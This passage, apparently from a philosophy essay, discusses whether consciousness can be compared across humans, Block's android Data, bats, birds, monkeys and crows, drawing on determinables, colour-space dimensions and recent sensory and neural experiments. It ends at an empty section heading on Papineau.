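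Disjunctive identities do not help in this way. When two mechanisms are fundamentally different, we accept two simple identities instead of one disjunctive identity. For example, molten glass hardens as it cools, but its molecules do not form a lattice. Scientists prefer to treat freezing and the hardening of glass as two processes, rather than define freezing as "forming a lattice or hardening without one" and count ice and glass as two cases of it. Block's example does not depend on his debatable claim that glass is strictly a supercooled liquid, since the many physicists who call it an amorphous solid also distinguish its hardening from the freezing of water.

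Applying this practice to phenomenality leads back to what he rejects, because it would give us two simple identities, one for human phenomenality and one for machine phenomenality. Dividing the property would therefore be good scientific method, but it is incompatible with phenomenal realism. Jade is different, because we lose nothing by admitting that "jade" is just a shared name.

Block has a second objection to disjunctivism. If water is H₂O, it makes no sense to ask why the two go together, and the same holds for any true identity. So if consciousness is "our realizer or Data's", there is no answer to why we and Data are alike in this respect and not in some other, or in none. A phenomenal realist will find that hard to believe. Balog attributes a harsher verdict to the philosopher Brian Loar: if only a disjunction of physical or functional states unites the instances of a feeling, physicalists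 have come close to denying that the feeling exists.

The disjunctivist can at least resist Kim's argument that pain is no more suitable for scientific laws than the disjunction of its realizers. As Block notes, if the two always occur together, one can argue instead that because the phenomenal property is real and figures in laws, the disjunction must be more suitable for laws than it seems. A property can also be unified from one point of view and not from another. Properties in economics and meteorology, for example, are often unified for those sciences but a mixture in terms of physics.

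Superficialism avoids a list of unrelated items, but it faces the earlier puzzle about effects of pain that common sense has missed. One could include every effect, known or unknown, in pain's role. But Data's physiology differs from ours, so the full role of his state differs too, and this version would rule out his feeling pain without argument.

The Harder Problem has two parts. First, physicalism should be our default view, but the only version we can imagine having good reason to accept is one on which all and only conscious creatures share a deep property that Data lacks. Second, if we set aside disjunctivism and superficialism because we could never confirm them, we should conclude that Data feels nothing, but we have no evidence that either view is false. Block therefore has to treat Data's consciousness as an open question, even though his general view would imply that Data is not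 conscious if those two views were ruled out.

### Whether a determinable would help

One might hope to ease the tension by treating Data's experiences and ours as determinates of one determinable. Block observes that this follows from Shoemaker's two-level view, on which Data would share phenomenality itself with us but no more specific phenomenal property.

This describes how much Data might share with us, but not what the sharing consists in. The accounts of determination that seemed promising for octopuses fail here or turn into views that Block has already considered. Hill's suggestion requires a broad physical property that silicon chips and neurons share, and the second and third conditions leave none that we know of. Wilson's account requires the realizers to share some causal powers. The only powers we know Data's realizers share with ours are those that produce the common-sense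 role, so this account leads to superficialism. If we can only list the realizers, we have disjunctivism. And if we say only that Data's feelings and ours are different ways of feeling something, we restate the overlap without giving its basis.

Thinking about determinables still helps somewhat. If Data could be conscious without having any of our specific experiences, evidence that his experiences would differ from ours does not show that he has none. But Block's naturalism still requires a physical basis for every similarity in consciousness, including the most general.

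A defender of the determinable can also use Block's careful wording of the second condition, which says only that we have no *reason* to think Data shares a suitable property with us, not that he lacks one. Nida-Rümelin pointed out that even superficial functional equivalence to us must bring with it a vast number of other properties, any of which might be the nature of consciousness. Block answers that some of these, such as having complex inputs and outputs, can be ruled out because mindless computers have them too, but he grants that others may be harder to dismiss. An unknown basis of this kind would suit the determinable, but we have no more idea how to confirm it than we do for the other two.

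### Why the question stays open

Block uses colour to explain why a phenomenal realist should take Data's consciousness seriously, even though functioning as we do does not guarantee consciousness. Suppose we ask Data whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow. People answer such questions by drawing on a complicated ordering of colour experiences, with several dimensions and with qualities at many levels of generality. Data's functional equivalence guarantees that he has an internal space with the same structure. Block argues that anyone who knows their own colour space from the inside has to take seriously the possibility that Data knows his from the inside too. We can easily miss this if we think of functional likeness as saying "ouch" when someone sticks in a pin.

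Block appeals to an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves the relations between the items. Funkhouser's test for a shared determinable requires more than this. We could match the colours in a box-shaped colour chart to positions in a box-shaped room so that similar colours went with nearby positions. The colours and positions would then have the same structure, but positions in a room do not differ in hue. Data's space might likewise have the same structure as ours without any of its points being a colour experience, or any experience. The match is a good reason to keep the question open, which is all Block claims for it.

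Many of Block's critics thought that physicalists could close the question of whether Data is conscious. Relativity implies that nothing accelerates past the speed of light, and physicists are not troubled that they can imagine an object that does. Physicalists could similarly say that if their view is true, there is no conscious Data. Block replies that relativity gives us reason to think such an object impossible, but physicalism gives us no reason to think a conscious Data impossible, since disjunctivism and superficialism are both forms of physicalism on which he may be conscious. Block imagines a prosecutor at Data's trial who argues that the android feels nothing, and who admits to ignoring these views only because nobody can see how to confirm them. Data could answer that he has no idea how to find out whether the prosecutor is conscious either.

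### Replies from McLaughlin and Hohwy

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, responding to Block at a conference in 2001, argued that we already have good reason to deny that Data is conscious. In his view, similar behaviour is evidence of consciousness only because it suggests that others are physically like us inside. We are confident that babies and paralysed people with advanced Alzheimer's disease are conscious, although they function very differently from healthy adults. We would not be as confident about a robot that did everything a baby does. McLaughlin concluded that when function and physical make-up suggest different answers, we go by the make-up, so Data's behaviour is little evidence of consciousness once we know that he has chips for a brain.

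Block gave three answers:

- Data does share a physical make-up with us in the disjunctivist's and the superficialist's senses, and McLaughlin has not shown that these are the wrong senses.
- Physical likeness is part of our reason for believing in other minds, but not all of it. If Data's behaviour and ours do not have the same physical cause, their common cause might still be consciousness itself, with a disjunctive or superficial basis or with no physical basis.
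- We cannot easily separate evidence about function from evidence about inner structure. In the nineteenth century, observers noticed that purple looks both red and blue but that nothing looks both red and green. From such facts they worked out that colour vision involves opposed pairs of colours, long before physiologists found the mechanism. If Data's colour judgments follow the same pattern, his visual machinery may have the same abstract structure.

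The first answer is the weakest. Any two things share some disjunctive property (a person and a stone are both "either a person or a stone"), so a likeness of this kind gives us no reason to think that Data feels anything. The second is more important because it explains how Data's behaviour could keep some of its force after we learn about the chips. McLaughlin can reply that the behaviour could have "some force" even if Data's make-up counts for more.

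McLaughlin returned to the subject in a later paper, "Could an Android Be Sentient?". He is a type physicalist, and according to Closer To Truth's *McLaughlin's Neurobiologicalism*, he holds that consciousness depends on its physical substrate and not just on functional organization. According to Phillips, McLaughlin now argues that we could have positive reason to extend consciousness from ourselves to Data only if superficialism were true. Since McLaughlin thinks it is false, he takes Data's very different make-up as a basic reason to deny that Data is conscious.

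Much now depends on whether superficialism is false. Against it, McLaughlin cites the billion people with radios, who together have the common-sense organization and, he thinks, no consciousness. He also describes real patients who seem to have feelings without the usual functional role, such as people who wake during surgery while paralysed. Block replies that we have no conception of how to find out that the billion people are not conscious. He also mentions Shoemaker's strategy for dealing with the patients, which counts a paralysed person's state as playing the normal role if the same brain, unaltered inside, could be part of a person in whom the state did play that role. Phillips finds McLaughlin's case indecisive because the paralysed patients' pain still affects their other mental states. Where almost no role is left, as in a newborn whose autonomic system has shut down, Phillips thinks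 it is much less clear what the patient feels. Phillips adds that we may be biased against the billion people because they are so unlike us, just as people tend to underestimate the minds of human outsiders.

Block seems to agree with McLaughlin that something about our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character, is probably essential to consciousness. He returned to the issue of machines in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025). Pautz and Stoljar point out that if this biological theory is true, Data has no experiences. Anyone who thinks the theory is probably true should therefore think that Data probably feels nothing. Block has acknowledged the tension, saying that the Harder Problem threatens his own view as much as Searle's. His position may not be strictly contradictory, because a belief can be probable without our having adequate evidence for it. But if the theory is probably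 true, describing the question about Data as wide open is misleading.

In *Evidence, Explanation, and Experience*, Hohwy (2004) objects that Block begs the question and overlooks how explanation can guide discovery. On his view, the best explanation of the evidence can lead us to discover consciousness in a creature physically unlike us, and can also confirm that we have read the evidence correctly.

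Block had said that nobody could argue for a disjunctive identity without first deciding whether Data's states are conscious. His own account of water suggests a way around this. He denies that we first find out that water and H₂O are in the same place and then infer that they are identical, and says that the two claims "stand or fall together" as parts of one explanation. Scientists might similarly accept the claim that Data is conscious together with a claim about what his consciousness consists in, if the two explained enough. But it is hard to say what they would explain, because Data's circuits already account for his behaviour, and a theory that adds consciousness has to explain something the circuits do not. Hohwy is right that Block has not shown this to be impossible, but nobody has yet described such an explanation for a case as extreme as Data.

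### Dualism and other ways out

Block draws a stronger conclusion in his later work on ground. He says that supposing Data's experiences are exactly like ours "leads immediately to metaphysical dualism". He means that the phenomenal likeness would have no physical ground, not that Data would have a soul.

In 2002, dualism was only one of three options if Data is conscious, along with disjunctivism and superficialism. In the later paper, Block is more critical of the other two. He excludes heterogeneous disjunctions from the start because they explain nothing, and he calls the common-sense organization a merely nominal similarity, too slight to be the basis of a shared feeling. But he does not claim to have refuted superficialism, so an exact match would put pressure on physicalists without leading "immediately" to dualism. The same pressure arises if Data feels anything at all, since Data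 and humans would then be alike in being conscious.

The 2002 paper ends with several ways to respond, and Block does not choose between them. We could accept the discomfort, since it involves no contradiction, and perhaps consciousness is unlike anything else that science studies. We could relax our standards for naturalism and treat the problem as a reason to believe disjunctivism or superficialism. Or we could restrict phenomenal realism. One such restriction is the Frege–Schlick view, on which we can compare experiences only within one person's life. A milder one allows comparisons between subjects who share the physical basis of the experience. Outside that group, comparisons have no answer, or a large class of them are false, and either Data is not conscious or there is no fact about whether he is.

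This milder restriction is the closest Block's list comes to a species-indexed view, and it is better than one based on species. It explains why you and your neighbour can compare headaches, and it does not exclude octopuses in advance. It also allows a person and an octopus to be comparable in one kind of experience but not another, if they share the physical basis of only the first.

The restricted view has trouble with gradual change. Phillips describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Tye in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time, each doing the work of the neuron it replaces. Tye thinks the person would remain conscious throughout. Suppose she has a twin who keeps her own neurons. At the start, it makes sense to ask whether the twins' headaches feel alike. On the restricted view, it no longer makes sense to ask this at the end. The question must therefore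 stop making sense at some point during the replacement, although neither twin has noticed any change in how her headaches feel.

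## Bat sonar and bird colour vision

Allen-Hermanson, in *Animal Consciousness*, distinguishes the "Distribution" question of which animals are conscious from the "Phenomenological" question of what it is like to be one of them. Discussions of bats usually concern the second question. Few people deny that bats are conscious, since they are mammals, but they perceive the world in a way that may be quite foreign to us. Thomas Nagel made them the standard example in a 1974 essay, which he later republished with a new preface in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024).

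Most bats navigate and find food by sonar, or echolocation, making high-frequency shrieks and listening for the echoes. Macpherson (2011), in *Taxonomising the Senses*, describes how a bat works out the size, shape and position of objects ahead from the delay before an echo returns and the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. It can catch a moth in the dark this way. Nagel saw no reason to suppose that sonar feels like anything people can experience or imagine.

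Nagel thought we could form a "schematic conception" of what it is like to be a bat. He thought we could tell from how bats are built and behave that their sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and that they feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust, but that we could not conceive the specific character of each of these experiences.

Nagel does not use Johnson's vocabulary, but he describes someone who knows a determinable without knowing the determinate. The phrase "some versions of pain" suggests that bat pain and human pain are specific forms of one general thing, which we know from our own case.

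Some of Nagel's general descriptions fit this pattern better than others. "Pain" describes how a bat feels, whereas "three-dimensional forward perception" describes the information it gets from sonar. A car with a laser scanner also has forward perception, presumably without feeling anything. Nagel also thought that even our most general terms for experience would probably not fit some conscious life on other planets. So he was not claiming that all conscious creatures have anything in common beyond there being something it is like to be them.

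### Conceiving an experience and sharing one

Nagel argues that we cannot imagine what it is like for a bat to be a bat. You can picture yourself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells you only what it would be like for *you* to behave as a bat does. You also cannot reach the bat's experience by adding to your own, subtracting from it or modifying it.

Your experience and a bat's may have something in common even if you cannot conceive of what the bat's is like. Someone who has tasted only sweet things and someone who has tasted only bitter things cannot conceive of each other's experiences, yet both have experiences of taste. Nagel makes a related point about Martians who try and fail to understand what it is like to be human. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, because we know what it is like to be us.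 However, being able to apply one concept to two creatures does not show that they share a property, as the example of jade showed.

Failures of imagination may still be informative. The philosopher Andrew Lee describes two ways to form a concept of an experience we have never had. We can extrapolate along a familiar dimension, as David Hume thought someone could with a missing shade of blue. Or we can recombine familiar experiences, as when someone who has never seen red while hearing a trumpet thinks of doing both together. If a bat's sonar experience differed from ours only in its position on dimensions we already know, a person who extrapolated perfectly could form a concept of it.

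Nagel claims that we could not reach a bat's experience by modifying our own, which suggests that sonar experience has dimensions ours lacks. If so, on Funkhouser's account, it could not belong with our experiences of sound or colour as another determinate of the same kind. But Nagel does not show that missing dimensions prevent us from imagining it. Human imagination is weak even within familiar dimensions. For example, few people can accurately imagine the taste of a new wine from a list of its flavours.

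### Objective phenomenology

At the end of the 1974 essay, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that creatures unable to have them could understand. In the 2024 preface, he rejects the common reading that he put consciousness beyond the reach of science, and says that science has to expand beyond the kind of theory found in physics. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, he also denies that he thought we could know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered bat echolocation, and others have since learned about bats' experiences, and Nagel counts their findings as results of the kind he had in mind.

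Lee has developed the proposal by asking which facts about an experience are open to every conscious creature. He calls a fact objective if no particular capacity for experience is needed to understand it. Mathematical facts are objective in this sense, and the fact that red looks like *this* is not. Lee argues that facts about the structure of experience are objective too:

1. A purely structural fact says only that something is an experience and that it has certain formal features, such as a number of dimensions or a pattern of distances.
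2. Any conscious creature has experiences, so its experiential capacities are enough for it to acquire the concept of experience.
3. Formal concepts do not depend on having had experiences with the corresponding form. Mathematicians understand a space with a trillion dimensions.
4. So no creature's experiential capacities prevent it from understanding structural facts about any other creature's experience.

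For example, we might learn that one family of an alien's experiences has exactly the structure of human colour experience, while another forms an unbounded, symmetrical space of seven dimensions. We would still not know the qualities of the experiences in either family, but we would have ruled out many possibilities.

Lee points out that a structural fact about alien experience can be extremely specific and still be accessible to everyone, whereas the quality of that experience stays hidden even at a fairly general level. This differs from Nagel's schematic conception, which suggests that we would understand the general features of alien experience and miss the specific ones.

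Objective phenomenology is better at showing that two creatures' experiences differ than at showing that they share a phenomenal determinable. Lee accepts that structural properties are not themselves phenomenal properties, since a physical object can have the same structure as an experience. *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary* (2013) even looks for a common structure in seeing scarlet and hearing a trumpet's blare. If Johnson was right that colour and pitch fall under no common determinable, experiences could share a structure without sharing a determinable. A mismatch in structure is stronger evidence of a difference, because determinates of one determinable are supposed to have the same dimensions.

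However, the structure is difficult to determine. Lee argues that even if we knew a creature was conscious and understood its body completely, these facts would not logically settle whether its experience has one dimension of variation or ten. Counting the types of receptor in an animal's eye therefore provides evidence about how many dimensions its experience has, but does not establish the number.

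### Whether sonar is hearing, sight or neither

A bat's ears pick up the echoes of its calls, so perhaps sonar is a kind of hearing. If it is, the bat's experience and ours might both be forms of auditory experience. Whether this follows depends on what makes a sense a form of hearing.

Keeley (2013), in *Nonhuman Animal Senses*, calls the general difficulty the "star-nosed mole problem". This mole has a striking, fleshy nose, which biologists had thought might detect electricity or chemicals before they established that it is an organ of touch. In 2002 Keeley had proposed four conditions for telling the senses of any animal apart, which Ross (2007), in *Common sense about qualities and senses*, lists in a critique:

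- *Physics*: the sense responds to a distinctive kind of stimulus, such as pressure waves.
- *Neurobiology*: it has its own organ, suitably connected to the brain.
- *Behaviour*: the animal can respond differently to different stimuli of that kind.
- *Dedication*: the sense has a distinctive importance in the animal's evolution or development.

Keeley wanted criteria that biologists could apply to other animals, so he left out the qualities that a sense detects, such as colour, and the way its experiences feel.

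By these criteria sonar seems to be a form of hearing, since bats detect pressure waves with their ears, but Macpherson finds the case less clear. Bats detect frequencies that people cannot, and their brains extract far more spatial information from sound than ours do. Sonar also does much of what sight does for us, because it locates solid objects at a distance, although it does not detect colour. We do not know whether a bat's experience represents the objects themselves or only sounds from which the bat judges where the objects are. Macpherson thinks that even if we knew all the facts, sonar would be like our hearing in some respects, like our sight in others, and like neither in the rest.

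She concludes that we need not force bat sonar into one of these categories. Stimulus, organ, what the experience represents and how it feels can serve as the axes of a space in which every actual or possible sense has a position. Bat sonar would lie between human hearing and human sight. This is a sensible way to classify senses, but only one of the four axes concerns how the experience feels, so two senses could be close together in the space and still feel quite different.

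Ross gives quality a larger role, arguing that a distinct sense must have its own "qualitative determinable", as vision has colour. Much like Johansson, he counts two qualities as belonging to the same determinable if a series of barely noticeable steps leads from one to the other. Ross applies this to pit vipers, which detect infrared radiation through pits on their heads. The pits would be organs of touch if the viper's infrared states connected by such steps to its sense of temperature, and organs of vision if they connected to its sense of light and dark.

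Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, objects to both accounts. Eyes and infrared pits both respond to electromagnetic radiation, yet biologists assign them to different senses, so the physics condition is not necessary for telling senses apart. He doubts that behavioural tests could settle whether the viper perceives heat or brightness. Even if it perceived brightness, he adds, we might hesitate to call this vision, because the pits pick out warm bodies in a way that eyes do not.

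Ross's idea suggests an experiment on bats, which hear ordinary sounds as well as echoes. Researchers could train a bat to respond to one echo, then change the echo in small steps into an ordinary sound and see whether the response weakened gradually. A gradual decline would be some evidence that sonar belongs with the bat's own hearing. It would not show whether the bat's hearing feels like a person's, because no single subject can go through a series of small steps from a bat's experiences to a person's.

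### Cones and colour spaces

Colour vision allows a more exact comparison, because scientists know a good deal about its mechanisms and structure. They describe the structure with a *quality space*, in which nearby points stand for colours that look alike. People can judge similarity directly, but with other animals, experimenters reward a response to one colour and measure how far the animal extends it to others. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, then finds the arrangement of points and the number of dimensions that best fit the data.

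The number of dimensions in colour vision depends partly on how many types of cone cell the eye has. A change in wavelength and a change in brightness can alter a single cone's response by the same amount, so the visual system has to compare the responses of different types of cone to tell them apart. Most people are trichromats, with three types that respond best to short (S), medium (M) and long (L) wavelengths. Dichromats have two. Most birds that are active by day have four, including one sensitive to ultraviolet or violet light.

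The table uses made-up cone responses to three lights. The second light is the first with ultraviolet added, and the third is the first with some deep red added. For simplicity, the table treats the bird's S, M and L cones as identical to ours.

| Viewer | Cone types | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Lights that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dichromat | S, M | 10, 60 | 10, 60 | 10, 60 | All three |
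| Trichromat | S, M, L | 10, 60, 40 | 10, 60, 40 | 10, 60, 80 | 1 and 2 |
| Bird | Ultraviolet, S, M, L | 0, 10, 60, 40 | 50, 10, 60, 40 | 0, 10, 60, 80 | None |

If the dimensions of colour experience depend on the cones, there are two for a dichromat, three for a trichromat and four for a bird, and one of them is roughly brightness in each case. Macpherson points out that a bee, whose three types of receptor cover ultraviolet as well as visible light, sees a flower in one way that depends on all its receptors together. Likewise, a bird does not simply see our colours with an ultraviolet tint added.

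The difference between a three-dimensional human colour space and a four-dimensional bird one is a problem for the idea of a shared determinable, because two such spaces fail Funkhouser's test. On his account, a person and a bird looking at the same poppy would have no kind of colour experience in common, however similar their eyes and brains were in other ways.

The same reasoning applies to people. In populations of European descent, about one man in fifty is a red–green dichromat. If creatures can share colour experience only when their colour spaces have the same number of dimensions, these men do not share it with trichromatic people. Some humans would then differ from others in the phenomenal character of their colour experience, as they do in Block's shifted spectra.

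### A more general determinable

One possible reply is that human and bird colours fall under a more general determinable that has no fixed number of dimensions. Shape seems to be such a determinable. Three side lengths fix a triangle, but a convex four-sided figure needs five numbers, such as the lengths of its sides and one diagonal. Triangles and squares are still both shapes, and bending one side of a triangle slightly outward turns it into a four-sided figure.

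If shape is a determinable, Funkhouser's condition is too strict. We need a replacement that still stops us from grouping colours with sounds, and Ross's series of small steps is a plausible one. He allows that an animal may perceive colour even if its colour space has more or fewer dimensions than ours, as long as the two spaces overlap. Even an animal that saw only shades of grey could count as perceiving colour.

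The drawback is that "colour experience" becomes less informative. We can know that two things have a shape without knowing along which dimensions we can compare them. Similarly, we could say that a hummingbird and a person both have colour experience without being able to say how the bird's experience of a poppy differs from the person's.

### One space as a slice of another

A more ambitious answer is that the smaller colour space lies inside the larger one, as a sheet of paper lies inside a room. The sheet is two-dimensional, but every point on it also has a height in the room. Perhaps a dichromat's colours are likewise a slice of a trichromat's, and ours are a slice of a bird's. Human shades would then have a value on the bird's extra dimension, but it would never vary independently of their values on the other dimensions. Funkhouser's condition would hold after all, because everyone's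 colours would be points in one large space.

A dimension can apply to a set of colours even if they do not vary along it, as shades of grey show. Someone who saw only greys would have a one-dimensional colour space running from black to white. That line exists within our own colour space, where the greys are neither reddish nor greenish, and neither yellowish nor bluish.

In 1958 the psychologists C. H. Graham and Yun Hsia described a woman who was colour-blind (dichromatic) in one eye only. She adjusted a light seen with her normal eye until it matched what she saw with the other. She matched longer-wavelength lights with a single yellow of about 570 nanometres, and shorter-wavelength lights with a single blue of about 470. Her colour-blind eye therefore seemed to give her a selection of ordinary colours. But her brain had developed with input from one normal eye, so the result may not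 hold for people who are dichromatic in both.

For a person and a bird, it is harder to say which slice of bird colour space would be ours, because many are geometrically possible. One is the set of bird colours in which the ultraviolet cones do not respond. On this choice, human white would be the same as a vivid bird colour, because a surface that reflects everything except ultraviolet should look strongly coloured to a bird, just as a surface that reflects everything except blue looks yellow to us. Another slice passes through the bird's own white, and in it the ultraviolet signal always balances the others.

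Geometry also cannot show that the contents of the slice are human colours, because, as with Data's colour space, a match in structure does not guarantee a match in quality. An argument that our colours are part of the bird's would have to draw on how the two visual systems work or where they came from.

Evolution provides a modest reason of this sort. Clark writes in *A Theory of Sentience* that a kinship between human and fish colour vision is not surprising, since the basic capacities for sensing are older than mammals. Early vertebrates probably had four types of cone. Most mammals kept two of them, and some primates, including our ancestors, later gained a third by duplicating a gene. Human and bird colour vision are therefore modified versions of one inheritance. But our distinction between red and green evolved late, so it may not correspond to anything birds inherited.

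### No common kind

The remaining answer accepts the mismatch and concludes that bird "colours" are not colours as we know them. Macpherson notes that it is tempting to describe bees this way. If seeing requires representing the colours that people see, then bees do something similar to seeing.

The claim that birds and humans share no phenomenal colour character is easiest to believe if a colour quality depends on its place in the whole colour space. A bird's red would then differ from ours because it has ultraviolet neighbours that ours lacks, and no bird colour could be exactly like any human colour. But this supports only a difference in specific character. Two reds with different neighbours could still both be colours, so a further argument is needed to rule out a shared general character, or determinable, such as colour.

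The answer also has the odd consequence that if an adult dichromat gained a dimension of colour vision and became a trichromat, all his colour experiences would change to a new kind, even those of the blues and yellows he already knew. He could not truly say that the sky looked the same as before, or even that it still looked coloured in the old sense. Scientists have tried something close to this with monkeys.

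### An added cone type in adult monkeys

Male squirrel monkeys are dichromats. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Katherine Mancuso and colleagues treated two adult males that lacked the L pigment. They injected a harmless virus behind each monkey's retina. The virus carried the human gene for the pigment into some of the monkeys' M cones, which then responded more strongly to long wavelengths.

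The researchers had trained the monkeys to find a patch of coloured dots among grey dots on a screen and touch it for a reward of juice. Before treatment the monkeys could not reliably tell two of the 16 hues used, a blue-green and a red-violet, from grey. About 20 weeks after the injections they began to succeed with both, and the improvement lasted more than two years. Many scientists had expected an adult brain to be unable to use a signal it had lacked since birth.

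The experiment suggests that the monkeys' colour space gained a dimension. If the pigment had changed in all of their M cones, the monkeys would still have been dichromats and would still have confused some hues with grey, though different ones. The researchers proposed that the new pigment split the monkeys' existing blue–yellow circuits into two sets, one of which could carry red–green information without any new wiring.

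What the monkeys experienced is much less certain. They may have seen a new pair of hues. But since only some cones changed, a red-violet patch could also have looked faintly mottled, and the monkeys could have learned to touch the mottled patch. Even if they saw new hues, the test does not show that these were like human red and green. It also does not show whether blue and yellow looked the same to them as before, as defenders of the slice would predict.

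Researchers could test part of this prediction by teaching a monkey before treatment that one shade of blue earns juice and a slightly different shade does not, then seeing whether it still chose the rewarded shade afterwards. Continued success would fit the idea that the old colours survive inside the larger space, although a monkey might also relearn the task quickly with colours that looked different.

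### Colour mixtures and wild hummingbirds

Four types of cone give birds a four-dimensional colour space only if their brains use all the differences between the cones' signals. Mary Caswell Stoddard and colleagues (2020), in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, tested whether broad-tailed hummingbirds in Colorado use the information from the fourth cone type, focusing on colours that no single wavelength can produce. The main one people see is purple, which appears when light stimulates the S and L cones much more than the M cones between them. A fourth cone type allows several more, including ultraviolet with green and ultraviolet with red.

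The team set up two feeders, one with sugar water and the other with plain water, and placed a light beside each. The colour of the light showed which feeder held the sugar. The researchers kept swapping the feeders' positions so that the birds could not rely on memory of where to go. Over three summers they ran 19 experiments and recorded more than 6,000 visits.

The birds learned to tell ultraviolet-plus-green from pure green, although the two looked identical to the researchers. They also told apart two mixtures of ultraviolet and red in different proportions. In control tests with the same colour at both feeders, they found the sugar no more often than by chance, so smell was not guiding them.

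These results support a colour space with more dimensions than ours, because the birds used differences that humans cannot see, but they do not prove that it has exactly four. An animal with three cone types could also distinguish ultraviolet-plus-green from green if one type responded to ultraviolet, as one receptor type in bees does. A stricter test would be whether a bird needs four adjustable lights to match every other light, whereas a trichromat needs three.

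The experiments also don't show how the mixtures look to the birds. Purple looks both reddish and bluish to us. Ultraviolet-plus-red might look to a hummingbird like a blend of two hues, or like a single hue that resembles neither. Ben Hogan, one of the researchers, said that we can only speculate about this. The answer matters for whether the experience can be shared, because if the mixture looks partly red, and red is the same quality for birds as for us, then we already know part of what the bird sees. The discrimination tests give no evidence about either condition.

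### A colour outside the natural human range

People can experience colours outside the familiar part of their own colour space. The sensitivities of the three human cone types overlap so much that no natural light stimulates the M cones alone. James Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, produced this isolated stimulation artificially. They first mapped the type of each cone in a small patch of a person's retina. They then tracked the eye's movements and delivered tiny doses of green laser light to the M cones, aiming not to stimulate the neighbouring cones.

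Five people, three of them co-authors, saw a small square of colour that they described as a blue-green of unprecedented saturation. The team named it "olo", after the coordinates 0, 1, 0, which stand for no response from the L cones, full response from the M cones and none from the S cones. The participants had to dilute olo with white to match it to the most saturated natural blue-green light. When the researchers jittered the laser so that it missed its targets, the square looked the ordinary green of the laser again.

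The experiment shows that humans can have colour experiences that natural light cannot produce, so the colours a creature has seen may be a poor guide to the limits of its quality space. But olo can be described without adding a fourth dimension to human colour space. The vision scientist John Barbur described it as a more saturated green and denied that it was a new colour. Whether or not it counts as new, people who have never seen olo can form a rough idea of it by imagining a vivid teal made more saturated. Nobody can do the same for ultraviolet-plus-red as a hummingbird may see it, because we do not know in which direction to extrapolate.

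Olo also has an advantage over the animal experiments because the participants could describe what they saw and compare it with colours they knew. Fong's team hopes to use the technique to imitate a fourth cone type by treating some of a person's existing cones as a separate type. If the person's brain learned to use the signal, she could report whether she saw new hues and whether familiar colours still looked the same beside them. Such a report would be better evidence than any now available that a three-dimensional colour space can remain unchanged as part of a four-dimensional one. To apply the result to hummingbirds, we would still have to assume that their four dimensions resemble hers in quality as well as in number.

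## Crows, fish and the reference of "conscious"

The hummingbird experiments left open how colours look to birds. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert asked the more basic question of whether a bird consciously sees anything at all. They trained two carrion crows to report whether a grey square had appeared on a screen.

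*The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) describes the procedure. A square appeared in half of the trials, sometimes bright and sometimes so faint that the crows detected it only about half the time. After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a red or blue cue came on. If there had been a square, the crow had to respond to red and ignore blue. If there had been no square, the rule was reversed. The crow did not know which colour was coming, so it could not prepare a movement during the delay.

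The researchers recorded 488 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region that does for birds roughly what the prefrontal cortex does for mammals. Of these, 262 responded selectively during the task. Some fired soon after a square appeared, and more strongly for brighter squares. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity predicted the crow's answer. For equally faint squares, these delay neurons were active if the crow went on to report a square and quiet if it reported none. They also tended to be active when the crow reported a square that had not appeared. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* puts the early response at about 225 milliseconds after the square came on, and the later one at about 380 to 1,000 milliseconds.

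In humans and other primates, researchers treat brain activity that follows the subject's report rather than the stimulus as a sign of conscious perception. They have usually linked conscious perception to the layered cortex of mammals. Birds have cortex-like layers in their sensory areas, but according to *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün 2025), the region with the delay neurons has none. If those neurons help make the crow conscious of the square, consciousness does not depend on layers in that region. The experiment does not rule out that it depends on the layers in the sensory areas.

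Nieder went further in the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds' brains for the first time* (2020), saying that the results "conclusively" show nerve cells producing subjective experiences. Gutfreund objects in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024) that the crows made a perceptual decision, choosing between "square" and "no square" on uncertain evidence. Every animal that acts on uncertain evidence makes such choices, and something in its brain must differ between them. The delay neurons could therefore encode a decision without any accompanying feeling. Nieder's team admits that its data don't settle whether crows have phenomenal consciousness, and Gutfreund thinks no experiment could.

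Gutfreund assumes that the crow either feels something or does not, and that we cannot tell which. Some philosophers think there may be no answer, because the word "conscious" does not pick out one property precisely enough to settle whether it applies to a crow.

### Two properties that go together in people

When a person consciously sees a square, her brain has a functional property and a neural property, which Birch (2022) calls F and N. F concerns what the brain does with the information. On the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, a stimulus becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts information about it to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. N concerns the cells that do the broadcasting, which in people include particular neurons in the layered cortex. Birch does not assume that the workspace theory is correct,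 only that F and N, like the states in Balog's example, always occur together in people.

Other animals may have F without N. Maldarelli and Güntürkün report that a pigeon's forebrain has the kind of wiring a workspace needs, with a few densely connected hubs linked to many specialised modules. Fish may have a workspace built from yet other parts. One proposal is that the hub in early vertebrates was the counterpart of the hippocampus, which mammals use for memory. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of the theory, has written that he would not be surprised to find the same sort of workspace in many birds and fish.

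The crow experiment does not prove that crows have F, partly because scientists disagree about what F is. According to recurrent processing theory, feedback within the visual areas is enough for seeing, and activity beyond them only makes what is seen available for report. If crows do have F but lack N because they lack the relevant cortex, then whether they are conscious depends on whether "conscious" refers to F or to N.

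The same kind of question could arise with a colour word. If a child learns a new word only from scarlet things, all the samples are also red, so we can't tell from them whether the word means scarlet or red. Usually we could find out by showing the child something crimson and asking whether the word applies. But nobody can show us a crow's experience and ask whether "conscious" applies to it.

### Papineau on consciousness-as-such

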